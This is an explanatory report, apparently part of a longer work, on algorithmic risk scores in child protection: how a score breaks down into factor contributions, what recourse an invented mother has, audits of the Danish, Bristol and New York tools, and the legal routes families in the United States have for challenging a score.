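contribution = weight × (this family's value − average value)

The table shows how this applies to an invented mother and a model with five predictors. Her brother, who left jail a few months ago, lives with her and looks after the children while she works nights.

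| Predictor | Her family | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals in the past two years | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.80 |
| Mother was in care as a child (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Adult at home was in jail in the past year (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Mother was under 20 when her first child was born (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Child's missed health checks in the past year | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
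| Sum | | | | +1.80 |

If the baseline total is −3.00, the family's total is −1.20. The logistic formula used for Allegheny's first model converts these totals into probabilities of about 5 percent for the baseline and 23 percent for this family. If the agency flags every family with a total of −1.50 or more (a probability of about 18 percent), it will flag this one.

The explanation describes the arithmetic accurately. The mother learns from it that the three referrals contributed most and that her perfect record of health checks helped slightly. It also gives her facts to check.

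The weight of 0.50 means only that, in past records, the predicted event was more common among parents who had been in care than among parents who had not but were otherwise similar on these predictors. Parents who had been in care may have had less support from relatives, or officials may have watched them more closely. The explanation would look the same in either case, so it does not show that her childhood in care makes her children less safe.

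The contributions also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the agency compares her only with families it is already investigating, who average 2.5 referrals but otherwise match the earlier comparison group. The baseline rises to −2.40 and the contribution of her referrals falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Her score has not changed, but the referrals now seem much less important than her childhood in care.

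People can easily read too much into such a list. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), some participants had a chatbot to help them understand a chart of what had affected an applicant's score. Its suggested questions included whether the chart applied to all applicants or only to this one, and whether paying on time more often would raise the score. A parent would need answers to similar questions, and a model with 279 variables would be much harder to explain than one with five.

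### What the mother could change

Algorithmic recourse tries to answer a more practical question: what is the smallest change that would give this person a better result? In the technical literature, recourse means only this kind of change, and not the wider process of correcting a score and having a decision reconsidered. The software searches for new values of the predictors that:

- bring the total below the cut-off
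- change only what the person is able to change
- cost the person as little as possible

This can work well in medicine. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) applies a similar method to a heart disease risk score and notes that most of the risk factors can be changed. A patient can act on advice to stop smoking or lower their blood pressure, and doctors have evidence from outside the model that doing so reduces the risk.

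The mother's total must fall by more than 0.30 to avoid a flag. These are the possible changes:

| Change | New total | Flagged? | Could she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend every health check | −1.20 | Yes | She already does |
| Not have been in care as a child | −1.70 | No | No |
| Have had her first child later | −1.45 | Yes | No |
| Have one fewer recent referral | −1.60 | No | Only by waiting, if nobody calls again |
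| Have her brother move out | −1.70 | No | Perhaps |

The only predictor fully under her control is already at its best value. If the software is allowed to change only that predictor, it will find no solution. If it can also change who lives in the home, it will recommend that her brother leave. The model has no variable for the help he gives. Without him, she would have nobody to look after the children at night, so they could be less safe even though the score is lower.

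The real model in *Better Together?* has much the same problem, because it relies mostly on a household's past involvement with child protection, which parents cannot undo. New York's method of selecting cases adds another difficulty, because a family that lowered its score could still rank among the highest if other families' scores fell too.

The mother has a better chance of getting the flag removed if one of the facts is wrong. For example, if one of the three referrals was about another family, correcting the record would lower her total to −1.60 and remove the flag. An explanation is therefore more useful to her for finding mistakes than for deciding what to change in her life.

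### How child welfare staff used explanations

The best-known test of such explanations in child protection involved staff, not families. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes work with screeners in Larimer County, Colorado, where a new model used 461 factors to predict removal within two years. The screeners wanted to know why the model gave a particular score and how much each factor mattered. The researchers built a tool, also called Sibyl, with several kinds of explanation.

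In the main test, 13 screeners read real descriptions of past referrals, with names changed and simulated data attached. Across 73 cases, they said the list of factor contributions helped in 91.8 percent. They said a "sandbox", which let them change a factor and see the new score, helped in only 16.4 percent. They never said the general ranking of the model's most important factors helped.

The list also confused people. One participant saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the score, and could not imagine how this protected a child. The missing dates may have lowered the score because records are incomplete when the agency has had little contact with a family. The list may have described the model correctly, but it did not make sense as an explanation of the danger to a child.

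The screeners had also asked for "what-if" explanations showing what could reduce a child's risk. Zytek and colleagues point out that the model could not provide these because its developers had not trained it on causal relationships. Screeners worried that people would mistake the sandbox for advice, and the researchers found that such explanations did encourage participants to read causes into the model.

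These results show what screeners liked, but the study did not measure whether explanations improved their decisions. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own judgement. One of the four researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped develop the model.

Parents might respond differently from screeners. The researchers also tested Sibyl on 12 data and social scientists with no experience of screening, who said they relied heavily on the model in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for screeners. A parent might also trust the number too much. But a parent knows whether the listed facts are true, which neither group in the study could check.

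### What English councils are told to explain

The Department for Education's April 2024 guidance for England comes closest to addressing this problem, although it is non-statutory and creates no right to an explanation. It defines explainability as the ability to understand and explain how a tool produced its output, and says that affected people should be able to challenge an output and, if necessary, appeal for it to be changed.

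Staff and families do not get the same information, however. The Department for Education's *Data Ethics Workbook* (2024) asks councils how a tool's users can understand and dispute its results. It asks only how everyone else, including families, can ask questions or raise concerns. The companion volume, *Explainers*, advises council staff on subjects such as data quality and procurement. It tells councils to explain how a tool works to the people it affects, which is less than explaining why a family received a particular score.

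Families may have had little say in this. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Guidance for Local Authorities on Data Analytics in Children’s Social Care* (2024) lists the groups the unit consulted over a year. The list includes children's organisations and data rights groups, but not parents.

The guidance suggests that councils avoid stigmatising families by showing staff the information that led to a score without the score itself. A social worker would then see three referrals and a recent jail term instead of "23 percent". If the council showed the invented mother the same list, she could correct a mistaken referral. But she would also need to know that a model had selected her case, or she might not realise why an old record now mattered.

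### Could disclosure invite gaming or endanger a child?

Agencies have reasons to be careful about disclosing what raises a score. Parents who know may try to avoid creating the records. The invented mother cannot change her childhood, but she could decide not to see a therapist. A hostile former partner might also make repeated calls if he knew that more calls raised the score.

These risks come mostly from publishing the list of predictors, and telling one family its own score adds little to them. People can also make malicious reports without knowing about a model. Jasmine Mitchell, another New York parent, told The Markup that she blamed two unfounded investigations on a former boyfriend and a disgruntled business partner. Allegheny County published its predictors in 2019, so researchers could look there for signs that families have started avoiding services. Without such evidence, gaming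 is a weak reason for never telling parents that a model flagged them.

The danger to children is a stronger objection. A violent parent who learned of a flag during an investigation might threaten a child into silence or leave before the next visit. He could also work out from details of the score who had spoken to the agency. These risks justify removing some details and waiting until the investigation is over, but they don't justify never telling a parent about a flag, especially if the agency found no abuse. In New York, the model scores only cases that the agency is already investigating, so the flag alone would not identify whoever made the original report.

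Disclosing the score could also hurt the parents it is meant to help. If the score became evidence in family court, a judge might give it too much weight, even though the agency's audit found that most such predictions are probably wrong. A parent's lawyer might want to see the score but keep it out of the hearing. An agency could tell the family the score privately and not submit it as evidence.

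## Why are these systems hard to audit?

An explanation can help one family find a mistake in its records, but it cannot show whether a model makes more mistakes about some kinds of family than others. To find that out, auditors have to examine many cases together, and usually only the agency holds the records they need.

### What an audit would need

A full audit needs five kinds of material, with the last three linked for the same children:

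| Material | What auditors can check with it |
|---|---|
| The model, including its weights | How a change in one fact alters the score |
| The training data | Which children are missing, and how staff recorded the target |
| The scores workers actually saw | Whether the software works in the office as designed |
| Workers' decisions | Whether the score changes what happens to families |
| Later outcomes | Detection rate and precision, overall and for each group |

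Auditors need the scores that workers saw, as Allegheny's software fault in 2016 and 2017 shows. The fault lay in the database queries, so auditors who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

### Obstacles

Child protection and juvenile court records are confidential, so agencies are reluctant to share them. Some records are also deleted, and once a Pennsylvania county has deleted an unfounded report, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the score the screener saw.

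Later outcomes are hard to interpret because the agency's own actions change them. Auditors can reduce this problem by using outcomes that other organisations record, as *Better Together?* did with hospital visits. However, they need the agency's cooperation to link the records.

Small agencies have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy reliably. Suppose a rural county removes 20 children in a year and its model had flagged 14 of them. The detection rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. If four of the 20 have a disabled parent, comparing their detection rate with that of the other 16 is almost worthless. The county could combine several years of data, but only if the model stayed the same, and agencies often retrain or replace their models.

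Contracts can also prevent inspection. The Department for Education warns English councils that there is little evaluation of suppliers' tools and that councils without their own technical staff may struggle to scrutinise them. The Bristol Cable (2021) reported that Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, learned more about a model Bristol had built itself than about systems other councils had bought.

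Finally, agencies often choose and pay their evaluators. A paid evaluator can still reach critical conclusions, but the client usually decides which questions the evaluation covers and whether to publish the results. Eticas examined the Latin American alert system under a confidentiality agreement, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), and its full report remains unpublished.

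### The audit of Denmark's Decision Support tool

In Denmark, social workers must make an initial assessment within 24 hours of a notification, the equivalent of a referral. Notifications rose by 41.8 percent between 2015 and 2019. Inspired by Allegheny's tool, a Danish research team built a model called Decision Support to help with these assessments. Two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

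Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, audited the model after obtaining its structure, weights and some details of its training through a freedom of information request. The training data was withheld for privacy reasons. The developers described some of their method by email but declined to share the code or the results of their own evaluation.

The developers had trained the model on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if any of these events followed within 180 days:

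- the authorities placed the child outside the home
- the authorities received a severe notification, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse, a crime by the child or a parent's substance abuse
- the authorities began a preventive measure, a legal category that can include a place in a youth club

The auditors could not establish which preventive measures the developers had counted.

The final model used nine predictors, including the child's age, recent notifications and past placements. It ranked children from 1 to 10, with a tenth of the predictions in each category. A predicted value of only about 0.24 was enough for a score of 10, which looks more alarming than that value.

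The auditors had no real cases, so they invented children and calculated their scores. They assumed that the model counted the new notification among the child's recent ones, but a case from the pilot suggests it did not. The tool gave a two-year-old a score of 1 after a new report of suspected neglect, while the formula gives at least 2 under the auditors' assumption. The last column shows the scores recalculated without counting the new notification as a recent one.

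| Invented child | Auditors' score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, no notifications | 8 | 8 |
| Aged 12, first notification, for example about skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| Newborn, first notification, about parents' substance abuse | 6 | 4 |

On either assumption, a newborn whose parents misuse drugs ranks below a 17-year-old with no notifications. The tool would normally score a child only after a notification. But if it doesn't count that new notification as a recent one, a 17-year-old whose first notification is for skipping school would also score 8.

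Hansen and colleagues call this age discrimination. In Denmark, older children have more notifications and placements, and the auditors suggest that younger children may be unable to disclose abuse. The model may still have predicted its target well, since teenagers are placed more often and the target included crimes committed by the child. Without outcome data, the auditors could not compare error rates by age. Their finding is strong evidence that the score was a poor guide to which child was in most danger, which social workers have 24 hours to judge.

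Some of the auditors' other criticisms are weaker. The developers rescaled the data before separating the training cases from the test cases, which let information from the test cases into the training. The auditors cite research in which similar methodological errors inflated AUCs by up to 0.35. But with 120,000 notifications, leaving out the test cases would hardly change the averages used for rescaling, so this mistake alone probably mattered little. The only AUC in the documents, about 0.75, came from an earlier version of the model.

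The auditors also used public statistics to estimate that roughly 70 percent of the cases in the training data had one of the target outcomes. The formula suggests a much lower figure, about 12 percent. It measures each predictor as a difference from its average, so the constant, 0.1175, should be close to the share of notifications followed by a target outcome. With the training data, the auditors could have calculated the share directly.

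A more serious problem for any future evaluation is that the social workers who see the scores also decide on placements and preventive measures, so a high score could prompt a placement that then makes the score look correct. In the pilot, social workers changed their own rating in 21 percent of cases after seeing the tool's score. One had rated a 16-year-old reported for a crime at 4, then raised the rating to 8 after seeing a score of 10. Another kept a rating of 9 for a two-year-old despite the tool's score of 1. Nobody told the parents or children in the pilot that an algorithm was assessing their case.

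The developers then built a new version using XGBoost, with a reported AUC of about 0.84. They said it was unbiased by gender and ethnicity but published no evidence for this, and they acknowledged that its predictions differed greatly by social class. They planned to try it in more municipalities, but paused after independent legal experts questioned whether they could lawfully test it on real cases. They paused before the audit was published, so the audit was not the cause. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build such models and found that none had been fully implemented. Their organisers had cancelled, paused or greatly changed every one.

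### What insiders, critics and journalists can see

Hansen and colleagues worked as outside critics, as did the ACLU-led team that analysed Allegheny's tool. The other main routes to scrutiny are evaluations that agencies commission and investigations by journalists. Each gives access to different evidence:

| Route | What investigators can usually see | What they often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
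| Commissioned evaluation | Real scores, decisions and outcomes, and the staff who use the tool | Anything outside the questions the agency asked |
| Analysis by outside critics | The formula, if the agency releases it, and how the score responds to changes | Real cases, the current version and what happened to the children |
| Journalism and records requests | Internal doubts, reviews the agency never published and the experience of families | Anything the agency withholds or never wrote down |

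In Bristol, a commissioned review and a later investigation by journalists uncovered different parts of the same failure. The city council and Avon and Somerset Police had built tools that scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. In 2023 Social Finance, a non-profit, reviewed this work for Bristol and a neighbouring council. Its findings apparently became public only after a records request, and Wilding and Burgess describe them in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*.

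The reviewers wanted to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. They could interview staff, who had noticed the scores getting worse. One employee wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars. The police had wanted one model for all five council areas they covered but could not get data from the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's data on children and relied on police records.

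Performance scores alone cannot show whether a model was ever deployed. The journalists obtained more than 36,000 scores for 13 police models used between 2017 and 2024. Eticas, which analysed them, found that most of the models had low precision, and that fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model would go on to offend. The police replied that they had never deployed the burglary model and that automated checks had kept running on an old file.

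Even basic facts, such as the number of models, remain unclear. Wilding and Burgess counted at least 23, while Avon and Somerset Police put the number deployed since 2013 at 40 to 50. Bristol City Council described its criminal exploitation score as a sum of risk factors rather than a prediction, because it had no clearly defined group of exploited children to train a model on.

The council stopped using both exploitation tools in 2023. Gary Davies, who had led the project, told the journalists that staff had never relied on the scores. Responses to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police kept a record of why they stopped, so outsiders cannot check his account. Critics can also face pressure. The campaign group Fair Trials took down an article about Bristol's database after Davies complained, according to The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026).

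### What public registers disclose

A public register could at least show auditors which tools exist. When Gillies, Gardner and colleagues (2021) sent records requests to English councils about their use of family data, no central list showed which councils were using the data or how. Central government departments must use the UK's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends it to the wider public sector, including the councils that run children's social care.

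In June 2026, the organisation list in the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* included 37 bodies, nine of them councils. The list is incomplete, since it omits Newcastle, which has a record. The register has no category for children's social care, so an exact count of children's tools would require reading every record. Even if all ten councils, including Newcastle, had registered one, that would be far fewer than the about 46 councils that told the Local Government Association they used Magic Notes in children's services.

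Ofsted, the national inspectorate, published *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)* in November 2025. It is a clearer example from children's social care than Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, which covers adult social care. The tool drafts parts of inspection reports on children's homes and does not score families. Ofsted was still developing the tool and gave no error rate in response to the form's question about the model's performance. It described plans to compare drafts and survey inspectors.

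Parents may learn more from their own council's website. Lambeth Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice* tells families that children's social care is testing the software, and East Sussex County Council explains what information its AI tools may process. Neither council is listed on the national register.

New York City's register is much fuller because city law requires agencies to report. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation lists 86 tools for 2025, including six from the city's child protection agency, ACS. Five of the six score children, and the other forecasts caseloads.

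None of the six entries gives an error rate, and none of the 18 details the city asks for concerns accuracy. ACS trained the model that selects investigations for review on about 815,000 records and tested it on another 205,000, but the entry omits the test results. For some of its other models, ACS states that no family appears in both the training and test data, but it doesn't say this about the review model. If one child's investigation was in the training data and a sibling's was in the test data, the model could look more accurate in testing than it would be with new families.

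The public knows something about the model's errors only because The Markup obtained an internal audit of an earlier version. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reports that critics consider the register imperfect. One weakness is the register's broad scope, because the city asks for the same details about a model that ranks children by risk as about a department's single use of Google Gemini to draw an app icon.

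### Who has to act on the findings?

Auditors can usually only make recommendations. Hansen and colleagues urged Danish authorities not to try the new version on real cases without another independent audit, but they could not require one. In Chile, the ministry responsible for a child alert system rejected the results of an external audit that had found the system measured poverty rather than safety, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

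Bristol's council withdrew its tools but has not said whether anyone checked what happened to the children they scored. Some may have missed out on help, and others may have come under suspicion. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that the councillor who chairs the children's committee did not answer when asked about this that year. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, responded to the findings by calling for national standards and independent oversight. The Department for Education's 2024 guidance, which councils do not have to follow, already advises them to test accuracy for different demographic groups and to set up independent scrutiny for high-risk tools.

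Internal oversight does not always happen in practice. Avon and Somerset Police state on their website that an ethics group reviews each data science project. A spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues. The force is now looking for an independent party to review its models.

A regulator with legal powers can do more, as when Victoria's information commissioner ordered the child protection department to block ChatGPT. New York's city council wants a similar authority for algorithms. In November 2025 it unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that was at least its third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms, according to City & State (2025).

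New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes an office that would audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints from the public. The bills also provide for corrective action and citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation. The office could start by asking ACS for the test results missing from the register.

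## How can a family challenge a score in the United States?

Families in the United States have no general legal right to appeal a risk score. They can challenge some of the decisions that follow it, such as a finding of abuse or the removal of a child, and the agency has to prove more as the consequences become more serious. But a screening score affects the first decision in a case, when families have the least protection.

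### What the family is owed at each stage

| Stage | What the family usually gets | How the score is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | No notice, hearing or lawyer | Helps decide whether the agency investigates |
| Investigation | An account of the allegations, but usually no appointed lawyer | Hidden from Allegheny's investigators; prompts extra reviews in New York City |
| Listing on a state abuse register | Notice of the finding and a right to appeal | No direct role |
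| Emergency removal | A prompt court hearing, within 72 hours in Pennsylvania, and usually a lawyer | No direct role |
| Termination of parental rights | A full trial, a high standard of proof and, in most states, a lawyer | No direct role |

At screening, parents usually do not know that anyone has called. If the agency investigates, the federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act requires states to have workers tell parents about the allegations at first contact. The Act does not require workers to mention a score.

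Parents can generally refuse to let an investigator into their home unless there is an emergency or a court order. In a case before the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2019), an agency that could not corroborate the allegations asked to inspect a family's home and test the father for drugs. When the parents refused, the agency asked a judge to compel them, and they objected that they had received no notice or chance to be heard. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Interest of Y.W.-B.* (2021) that a judge needs probable cause to order a home inspection. A high score based mostly on old records would probably not establish probable cause, because it is not evidence of what is happening in the home now.

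Some of the protection at this stage comes from statutes, which legislators can change. Community Legal Services, a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia, describes a ruling in which a Pennsylvania court refused to allow compelled drug tests because the child protection statute did not authorise them. The court did not decide whether the Constitution forbids them.

Most parents first get a lawyer when the case goes to court, after the screening decision has been made. Allegheny County's *Parents Handbook 2022* (2022) tells parents to call their lawyer as soon as they know their first court date, and directs those who cannot afford one to a bar foundation project.

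The federal act also requires states to let people appeal against an official finding of abuse or neglect. A parent who wins can have her name removed from the register. But the hearing concerns whether she abused or neglected the child, and it need not examine why the agency investigated her.

### What the Constitution requires

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A court first asks whether the state has taken something the amendment protects. If it has, the court decides what procedure the person should have had.

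In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out the test for that second question. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without holding a hearing first, and the court ruled that it could. Courts have since weighed the same three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
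- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) applied this test to the termination of parental rights. New York courts could end a parent's rights even if the evidence showed that neglect was only slightly more likely than not. The Supreme Court ruled that a state must present at least clear and convincing evidence, because parents have so much to lose and the evidence depends heavily on subjective judgement.

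Abuse registers fall between these extremes. In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), a federal appeals court heard the case of a mother whom New York had listed on its register after she slapped her daughter. Damage to reputation alone is not enough for a due process claim, but child-care employers had to check the register, so the listing also kept her out of jobs. The state needed only "some credible evidence" to list someone, and about three-quarters of those who asked for removal eventually succeeded. The court took that as a sign that the procedure made too many mistakes, and found it unconstitutional.

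A confidential score is a much weaker basis for a claim because it does not damage a parent's reputation or keep her out of a job. Families also cannot cite a rate of successful appeals, as Valmonte did, because there are no appeals.

The invented mother's score crosses the cut-off only because the agency has recorded another family's referral under her name. Under the *Mathews* factors, she has a reasonable argument for some disclosure. An investigation is intrusive, she could easily spot the mistake, and sending her the list of facts after the investigation would be a small burden on the agency. Her argument for a hearing before the investigation is weaker, because a hearing would delay a visit to a child who might be in danger and could warn a violent parent.

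However, a court may never consider those factors, because an investigation leaves her children in her custody. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), another federal appeals court said the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free from child abuse investigations. Her lawyer would have to show that the score led to something more serious, such as a removal. That is hard to show if a caseworker visited the home and a judge heard evidence between the score and the removal.

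If an agency leaves a child in danger after a low score, the child has even less chance of winning a constitutional claim. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned a boy whose father beat him severely after the county had received several reports of suspected abuse. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require a state to protect a child from a parent if the child is not in state custody. State law may allow other claims.

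### Lessons from benefits and teaching

Due process claims have had some success against algorithms that affect people's benefits or jobs. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after its health department used a formula to set each person's budget for Medicaid care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho said in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) that the department's notice made it very difficult for people to work out why their budgets had fallen.

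The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes the judge's objection to a notice that said only that "several factors may have affected" a person's budget. The judge wanted the notice to identify the factors that had actually changed each budget. A federal appeals court upheld an order barring the department from cutting budgets until it sent proper notices. In 2016 the district court found that the department was arbitrarily depriving people of their property rights. It ordered substantial new safeguards, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

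Teachers in Houston sued their school district over its use of a private company's scores, which rated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The company treated its method as a trade secret, and low scores could cost teachers their jobs. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the due process claim could go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order the company to disclose its method, but suggested that the district might instead have to stop using secret scores for dismissals. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, and the case settled before trial.

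Families who are scored face the problem described in both rulings. A parent who is told only that her household is "high risk" is in much the same position as someone in Idaho who received the vague notice. If she had a list of the facts that raised her score, she could find a mistaken referral among them.

But these rulings depended on interests that a screening score does not clearly affect. The Idaho plaintiffs were losing money for services they were entitled to, and the Houston teachers could lose their jobs. Medicaid law also specifically requires notices to give reasons, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) explains. No equivalent federal rule requires a child protection agency to give reasons for investigating.

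The Idaho and Houston reasoning would apply more directly if an agency used a score to cut a service that a family was legally entitled to. The same reasoning would also help a parent contest a score used as evidence for removing her child. Allegheny's high-risk protocol is harder to classify because it makes an investigation the default but lets a supervisor override it. Courts are more likely to intervene if records show that supervisors rarely override the default.

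### Disability and race discrimination

Discrimination law may offer a better route, because the family does not have to show that an investigation took away its liberty or property. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local government. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including child protection agencies.

Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits screening tools that single out people with disabilities. Allegheny's model uses records of mental health and addiction care, which can reveal a disability. Its developers say these records are relevant to a child's safety.

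The ADA regulations allow safety requirements based on actual risks but not on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about people with disabilities. A predictor's weight does not fit clearly into either category. It is based on real records, so the county can argue that it reflects an actual risk. But it applies a group average to a parent who may be managing her condition well. And because the model predicts removals, past discrimination by officials could increase the weight.

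In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a Section 504 rule that bars child welfare agencies from denying custody or ending parental rights because of stereotypes about disability. The rule also requires tools that assess parenting ability to be based on evidence and to measure actual parenting ability, and a qualified professional must conduct the assessment. A parent could argue that a risk model fails this requirement because it predicts removal instead of measuring parenting ability. The county could reply that the model is a screening tool and does not assess parenting.

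The Section 504 rule took effect in July 2024, and Texas and 16 other states challenged it in court that September. If the government withdrew the rule, Section 504 would still prohibit disability discrimination, but parents would lose the rule's specific provisions on child welfare.

The Justice Department could use the ADA to investigate Allegheny's tool without waiting for a family to obtain its score. An Associated Press report published by WESA (2023) describes the department's interest as a significant turn towards possible legal consequences. It also mentions a complaint that Robin Frank, the Hackneys' lawyer, filed the previous October for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

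Department lawyers contacted Frank before she filed the Hackneys' complaint, according to ABA Journal. She said the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023, but the department declined to comment. It does not appear to have published any findings about the tool, so families cannot rely on the inquiry as a ruling in their favour.

The Justice Department found that Arizona's child protection agency discriminated against disabled parents. In one case, the agency delayed returning a child to a mother with autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder because of general concerns about her disabilities rather than anything she had done. The finding concerned staff decisions, not an algorithm, but a parent could use the same reasoning to challenge a model that uses a diagnosis in its score.

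Federal disability enforcement in child welfare continued in 2026 with different priorities, but the two Justice Department actions described here do not concern risk scores. In February the department reached an agreement with Alabama under Title II of the ADA about the schooling of disabled foster children, according to the Southeast ADA Center's *Justice Department Secures Agreement Reforming Alabama’s System for Educating Students with Disabilities* (2026). In July it said it would stop relying on its guidance about unnecessary institutional care, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reported.

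A parent can also sue under the ADA without the department's help. But some state courts have refused to accept the ADA as a defence when an agency seeks to end parental rights, and federal courts are often reluctant to interfere with an ongoing state case.

Race claims are harder to win. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can enforce it only against intentional discrimination. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee has a similar limit. A Black family therefore cannot win under either law just by showing that a model flags Black children more often. The family would need evidence that the agency meant to treat them worse because of their race, and Allegheny's developers left race out of the model.

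### Federal encouragement of predictive models

Federal rules on AI do little for a family that has been scored. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover the states and counties that screen referrals.

President Trump's executive order on foster care, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), encourages states to use predictive analytics to recruit and keep carers, match them with children, and direct federal money to where it works best. It does not mention screening referrals, and it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

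The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that funds child welfare programmes, has since promoted a wider range of uses. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) lists hotline screening first. It argues that most manual risk assessments are slow and predict poorly, while automated models are more accurate and consistent. In its announcement of new grants, ACF also argues that models can prevent unnecessary entries to foster care by directing low-risk families away from the system, and can speed up the response to high-risk cases.

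ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) provides a total of $6 million for ten agencies over three years. ACF asks applicants to involve families in designing and overseeing their projects. Applicants must also monitor their models, review the risk thresholds and consider when staff should be able to override a result. The project requirements do not include telling a family its score or letting the family appeal it.

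In August 2026 the Indiana Department of Child Services announced in *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) that Indiana was one of the ten, with a grant of about $600,000. Alex Adams, who leads ACF, said that every state can already claim federal money towards such models, and Fox-Sowell reports that it covers half of certain costs. More families may therefore receive scores before they gain any way to contest them.

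### New laws in Colorado and New York

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it will never take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement in May 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The law covers software that materially influences important decisions, including those about "essential government services". Organisations must tell people that they use such software, which they can do with a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct factual errors in the data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

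These rights probably would not help a parent whose high score led to an investigation. The law does not mention child protection, and it applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a county agency. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) assumes that state agencies will have to comply, but counties run child protection in Colorado.

Even if counties are covered, the rights to an explanation and a review depend on an "adverse outcome". The law defines this mainly as losing or being refused an opportunity or service, or getting worse terms. An unwanted investigation does not fit the definition well. A family would have a better argument if a county refused its request for help because of a low score.

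The law also does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction, only inaccurate facts about the person. It exempts software that only drafts or summarises information for a person to review, which probably includes many AI tools for writing case notes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A federal court has put enforcement on hold until the attorney general has finished writing the rules and the court has ruled in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

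New York State has twice passed stronger rules for government algorithms and then repealed them before they took effect. The first law, in December 2024, required impact assessments and human review, but legislators removed both in February 2025. They restored much of this in a December 2025 law and repealed it again two months later. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, criticises the act for protecting public-sector jobs at the expense of better services, but its account of the repeals in *New York's LOADinG Act* draws on the bills themselves.

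New York State still keeps an inventory of AI systems, and state agencies must publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Under the State Senate's *S. 8831*, cities and counties must list theirs "to the extent feasible". Neither these rules nor New York City's reporting law gives a parent in the city a right to know whether the child protection agency's model flagged her.

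### What a parent's lawyer can obtain

A lawyer's best opportunity to get the score usually comes after the agency has taken the family to court. Pennsylvania's rules for these cases, reproduced in State Rules' *Part 13 · Pre-adjudicatory Procedures*, allow discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The lawyer should first ask the agency informally. If it refuses, the lawyer can ask the judge to order disclosure. The rules protect the opinions and legal theories of the agency's lawyers, but that protection would not normally cover a score that software produced during screening.

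The case file may not contain the score, because Allegheny's investigators never see it. The lawyer should therefore ask specifically for the screening records:

- the score or protocol message that the screener saw, with the date and the model version
- the facts the model used about each person in the household
- the screener's and supervisor's reasons for investigating, including any override
- any later corrections to the records or the score

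The list of facts is probably the most useful of these, because the parent can check it. The lawyer can also request policies and contracts under public records law. The journalist Morisy (2017) made such a request about Allegheny's tool in *Allegheny County Department of Human Services Predictive Algorithm for Child Welfare*. These documents may explain how the tool works, but not why it flagged a particular family.

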